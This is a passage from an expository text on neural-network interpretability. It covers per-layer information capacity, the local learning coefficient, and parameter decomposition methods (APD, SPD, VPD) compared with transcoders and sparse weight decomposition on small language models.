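A total for the whole network doesn't show which parts hold the information. Tan and colleagues placed adapters of about 37,000 parameters in different parts of the small model. Adapters on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and those on the attention layers stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, the gap was more than fourfold. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter can change the prediction at a position directly, while an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier positions.

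Tolerance to compression also differs by layer type. Xu tried to predict accuracy loss under low-rank compression from the share of parameters kept multiplied by the average stable rank of the weight matrices. For the compression method whose losses were easiest to predict, the correlation on held-out cases was 0.89 for attention layers and 0.84 for MLP layers, but for all layer types together it was at most 0.77. Xu chose the formula from dozens of candidates, so these figures may be optimistic. Even so, they suggest that a single formula for a whole network combines layers that respond differently to compression.

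The LLC can be restricted in a similar way. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) let only one attention head's weights move during the random walk. They used these estimates to follow how the heads of a two-layer transformer took on different roles during training. They could also change the text used to measure the loss, to see which kinds of data a head's weights were tuned to.

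These local estimates can add up to more or less than the total. If only w₁ + w₂ affects the output, each weight has an LLC of ½ when the other is fixed, but the pair also has an LLC of ½. If the excess loss is w₁²·w₂² and both weights are zero, each has an LLC of 0 when the other is fixed, because changing it alone doesn't change the loss, but the pair has an LLC of ½. A head with a low LLC may therefore be free to change only as long as another head stays as it is.

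Even knowing exactly how many bits each part of a network needs would not show what those bits are for. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on questions about personnel records in two ways, once with ordinary supervised training and once with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers that it sampled itself. They planted some secret codes in the training data. Both adapters answered every question about new records correctly, but the supervised adapter had also stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets, while the other had stored none. The adapters had the same number of parameters, and the difference appeared only when the researchers tested them on the secrets.

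## Can description length separate a network's parameters into mechanisms?

A network rarely needs all its parameters for one input. For example, a language model does not need what it stores about German grammar to close a bracket in Python code. If a researcher could split the parameters into parts and find which ones each input needs, a list of those parts would be a short description of how the network handled that input. Parameter decomposition looks for the split that makes these lists as short as possible.

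### A separate description for each input

We can write a network's parameters as one list of numbers, θ. A parameter component is another list of the same length, and the components add up to θ. In the two-weight network, θ = (1, 5), and one way to split it is (1, 0) + (0, 5). An input with x₂ = 0 needs only the first component. In a larger network, a component can spread over many weights in several layers, and one weight can belong to many components, as we would expect under superposition.

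Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, calculated how many bits such a description takes. If recording how strongly one component affects the output takes α bits, recording this for all C components takes C·α bits per input. Identifying only the components that matter and recording their effects takes log₂ C + α bits for each. With 10,000 components, 200 of them in use and α = 8, this shortens the description from 80,000 bits to about 4,300.

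This count needs a charge for complexity, because otherwise the whole network could be a single component that every input uses. Braun and colleagues charge for rank, so the description length for one input becomes

Σ (log₂ C + α·rank),

where the sum runs over the components in use, and a component's rank is its total over all the weight matrices it spans. Two rank-one matrices take 42.6 bits as separate components and 29.3 bits as one component of rank 2. Merging them saves bits if inputs always use both, but wastes bits if inputs often need only one. The value of α therefore sets how finely the method divides the network. At α = 0 everything merges into one component, and at very large α every component has rank 1.

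### Why adding up is not enough

Suppose a network computes y = 3x with a single weight. We could split the weight into three components, 3 + 3 − 3, and say that positive inputs use only the first and negative inputs only the second. The components add up to the weight, and each input needs just one of them, but the network doesn't have separate mechanisms for positive and negative numbers.

To exclude such splits, Braun and colleagues required that any combination of unused parts be removable, wholly or partly. Bushnaq and colleagues later applied this standard to their language model. On a positive input, the second and third components are supposedly unused. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only the third gives a weight of 6 and doubles the output.

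The same trick works on a network of any size. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example, and one more component to correct the sum. Each description then lists a single component, but together the components form a lookup table that would be useless on a new input. This split also fails the removal test, because switching on the components for other examples ruins the output.

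### Recovering known mechanisms in toy networks

Nobody can test every combination of partial removals, so each method approximates the requirement. Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the largest estimated effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. Other terms in the training objective keep the sum of the components close to the original parameters and push each component towards low rank.

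They tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, and a column matters only when its feature is present, so the five columns are natural candidates for mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, could find at most two because the matrix has only two rows. APD found all five, with components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns but were about 11% too short.

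A second network computes 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), with only 50 neurons, so every neuron has to contribute to several functions. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components at random, the output barely changed if the component for the active input remained, but changed a great deal if that component was removed. Some components also partly computed a second function. In a third network, which spread the same task over two layers, more components covered two functions.

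APD was impractical for larger networks. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components an average input would use. For the 100-function network, Braun and colleagues set this number to 1.28. When they lowered it to 1, more components covered two functions completely.

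Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method called SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent is the product of a column and a row. The row measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction, and the column gives the direction of the resulting output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as superposition requires, and researchers can later group them into larger components.

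SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a learned prediction. For each subcomponent, a tiny network predicts its causal importance g, between 0 and 1, on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output close to the original despite these random ablations while pushing every g towards zero. Researchers no longer have to specify in advance how many parts an input uses.

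With 20 subcomponents available for the five-feature network, SPD used five, and their lengths were within 1% of those of the true columns. It also worked on a network with three layers of neurons, where APD had struggled. In another test, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input, into the middle of the five-feature network. Methods that look for directions in the activations can keep dividing such a layer into more specialised features. SPD used two subcomponents for this two-dimensional matrix and ten for a ten-dimensional one, the fewest that can add up to each matrix.

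### Choosing the worst ablations

Random ablation can miss rare but damaging combinations. Suppose 100 unused parts each shift a logit by 0.01, half up and half down, so their effects cancel. If we shrink each part by a random amount, the typical error is about 0.03. If we remove only the parts that push downwards, the error is 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a search for harmful ablations in adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026.

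1. A second network takes the language model's activations and predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token position.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by g + (1 − g)·r, where r is between 0 and 1. It chooses one set of values of r at random and another by gradient ascent, which looks for the values that do the most damage.
3. It measures the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of each ablated model.
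4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to reduce this divergence, while penalties push the importances down.

Whatever remains of a weight matrix after subtracting its subcomponents also counts as a part, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. The importance of this remainder is always zero, so training discourages the method from leaving anything useful in it.

An unrestricted search would reject some reasonable decompositions. For example, the 100 parts in the example above might belong to circuits that the input does not use, and their small effects might be ordinary interference. To keep such interference from counting against a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same values of r to a whole batch of texts when they evaluate it, so an ablation scores badly only if it does damage across many texts.

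One penalty raises each importance to a power p, which falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, and sums the results to keep few subcomponents important at any position. It cannot separate two mechanisms that share one rank-one matrix. In earlier decompositions, some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when the activation along their input direction was positive and the other when it was negative.

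A second penalty is therefore larger per use for subcomponents that are used often. A subcomponent that is fully important at s positions in a batch adds s·log₂(1 + s), which is about 9,970 for s = 1,000. Two subcomponents with 500 positions each add about 8,970 in total. Splitting lowers this penalty by roughly one bit per use, whereas the first penalty is 1,000 in both cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mainly because it worked, but they also justify it as a code length. An error in a stored subcomponent does damage at every position where the subcomponent matters, so one that matters at 10,000 positions must be stored more precisely than one that matters at 100. If the damage grows with the square of the error, keeping the total damage equal requires errors ten times smaller, which takes about 3.3 more bits per number. The same reasoning gives the classical rule of ½·log₂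 n bits per parameter.

Subcomponents can then be grouped into components using another description length. If there are k groups, each use of a group takes log₂ k bits to name it plus α bits for each unit of its rank. The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups until merging no longer shortens the description. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two subcomponents are used equally often. If half of each one's uses coincide with the other's, merging them saves bits only when α is below 6.6. If 90% coincide, merging saves bits whenever α is below 60.

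Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and seldom used the groups, because individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. Their procedure considers only subcomponents used at the same token position, so it can miss a circuit whose parts act on different tokens.

### What the decomposition found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices in their four-layer language model, about 28 million parameters in total, leaving out the embedding and output matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 counted as live, with an average importance above one in a million. About 205 of these were in use at a typical token position.

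The live subcomponents were spread unevenly, with 3,709 in the first layer and only 848 in the second. The second layer's query matrix has 589,824 entries but only 15 live subcomponents. A norm or a count of nonzero weights would not show how little of this matrix the model needs.

A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent in the same layer were in use at more than 96% of positions. Together they raise attention to the previous few tokens in several heads at once. Removing this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have shown only part of this mechanism.

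The table gives the model's loss when different sets of subcomponents are active. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| What is active | Loss (nats) | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
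| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 subcomponents per position are those with importance above 0, so the corresponding loss is 2.94. The short description therefore describes a noticeably worse model, which typically gives the right token about a fifth less probability.

The search for harmful ablations found larger failures. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents leaves the model worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think much more is achievable.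 They do not know how much is needed for descriptions of single inputs to combine into an account of the whole network.

The description is also short partly because it leaves out the full set of subcomponents and the network that predicts their importances. The live subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, so the full set is about as large as the matrices it came from. The saving is that each input uses only 1% to 3% of that many numbers. The network that predicts the importances is much larger than the language model, with about 540 million parameters compared with 67 million, based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report. Finding which subcomponents a new input uses requires this network or a separate search.

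The tests so far support the claim that the approach can find interpretable parts in a small model. Bushnaq and colleagues went further in a forum post, calling it "more-or-less ready" for larger models.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to VPD for MLP blocks is the transcoder, a wider layer that researchers train to reproduce a block's output with only a few units active on any input. Because a transcoder is a new layer, it can compute the same output differently from the original block, whereas VPD subcomponents always use the original model's architecture and nonlinear functions.

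When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, the loss rose less with VPD than with standard transcoders for the same number of active parts, under all three ways they counted the parts. But this comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while standard transcoders train to reproduce each block's output.

When the transcoders also trained on the final predictions, VPD lost its overall advantage. The best transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 0.18 nats when tested on those activations, but the rise was 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each transcoder received activations already distorted by the transcoders before it. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in both tests. The transcoders had adapted to one way of inserting them, so their small loss increase in the first test is poor evidence that they had copied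 each block's computation.

Transcoders also keep dividing features as they get more units. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of live subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to transcoder size. This test counted a subcomponent as live if it was used at least once per million tokens, which gives a lower total than the 9,972 above for the same decomposition. VPD's count therefore depends on the threshold, but not much on capacity.

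### Changing one part by hand

If a subcomponent has a specific function, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the output direction of one of them to strongly favour the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edited model predicted "o" more often after these characters.

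The researchers compared this edit with LoRA adapters for the same matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the hand edit but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. They chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so it was a favourable case for the edit.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a hackathon project that fine-tuned the same model through its subcomponents. Results improved when the author trained only a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Each project is a single case, but both show that the descriptions can help a researcher choose where to intervene.

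### Do the parts belong to the network or to the objective?

Even in toy networks, the number of components found has depended on the method and its settings. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD split the same matrix into 50 subcomponents that were all used together, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's answer to a poorly chosen setting. But SPD also split the matrix into about 100 parts when the penalty on importance was too strong. The VPD paper reports that this splitting largely disappears when the masks can no longer take negative values. Each correction is plausible, but without a known answer a researcher might not have noticed that anything needed correcting.

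No one knows the correct way to divide a language model into parts, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether VPD found the same parts from different random seeds. They matched each direction or part in one run to the most similar one in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| What they compared across seeds | Average similarity of best matches |
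|---|---|
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each block's output | 0.81 |

The runs agree far more than they would by chance, but most subcomponents have no close counterpart. Some of this disagreement may be harmless. For example, a two-dimensional identity matrix can be split into one piece for each axis, or into two pieces along axes rotated by 45 degrees. If both pieces are always in use, both splits describe the same mechanism. Grouping the subcomponents should remove this kind of disagreement, but the groups barely agree more than the subcomponents do. Poorly tuned grouping may explain this, but the results would look the same if the method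 had found different mechanisms in each run.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one. In that case, a subcomponent can have a real causal role without being one of the network's natural parts. The approach also assumes that mechanisms add together in parameter space. Braun and colleagues showed that this holds approximately in their toy networks and regard it as an open empirical question for other networks.

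Sparse weight decomposition (Yan and colleagues, August 2026) uses a different objective and finds different parts. It replaces a matrix with the product of two sparse matrices and limits the number of nonzero entries in these factors, so each unit between them reads from only a few input coordinates and writes to only a few output coordinates. The method fits the factors to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, or the matrix itself if there is no sample. It has no network that predicts which units each input uses.

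Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their method matched the loss of the trained alternatives with less than 1% of the data. At matched loss, its circuits usually needed fewer connections to preserve a task, and removing fewer connections was usually enough to damage it. The original version of VPD did not preserve the model well enough to be included in the circuit comparison, so they used a variant that trains on the matrix's output instead of the model's predictions. The results therefore don't show how the circuits would compare with those from a successful run of the original VPD.

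Counting connections also favours a method that minimises them. A VPD subcomponent may connect to every coordinate of the residual stream and still have rank 1. Its rank does not depend on the stream's axes, whereas the sparsity of Yan and colleagues' factors does. Yan and colleagues shorten one fixed description of the matrix, while VPD shortens the list of parts for each input. Yan and colleagues' method also does not train the unused units to be removable in every combination.

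### Describing parameters and describing computation

The description length counts subcomponents but not the interactions between them, so a short list of parameters may not be a short explanation of what they do. Suppose two subcomponents feed the same ReLU neuron, one adding 3 to its input and the other subtracting 2. The first alone gives an output of 3 and the second alone gives 0, but together they give 1. Explaining that output requires knowing how the two interact. Such interactions can happen at any of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP block of Bushnaq and colleagues' model.

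Conversely, a simple computation can have a high rank. An identity matrix with 768 rows has rank 768, so with α = 8 it adds more than 6,100 bits to the description of every input that uses it. "Copy the input" is a much shorter description of the same computation. Braun and colleagues note that a computation spread over two layers may also have a higher rank than essentially the same computation in one layer. They suggest that a version of the local learning coefficient might measure simplicity in a way that does not depend on layers, but they did not test one.

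Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the description length of the parameters in use is only a proxy for the description length of the computation. They know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they do not claim that rank and frequency of use are the best substitutes.

Their analysis of bracket closing shows how much a small graph can leave out. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents lowers this to 0.046, so they have a causal role. A graph of only 14 subcomponents predicts the bracket correctly when everything else is off. But it fails completely when a search can choose which of the other, supposedly unimportant subcomponents to switch back on. Pruning to a graph that still works under such a search keeps a far larger graph.

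Even the larger graph gives only gradient-based estimates of how strongly each part influences the others. It does not give the function that computes a part's output from its inputs, so the graph alone is not enough to compute the model's prediction. A preliminary study of the MLP neurons suggested that subcomponents interact more simply than they might in the worst case, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider encouraging but far from conclusive.
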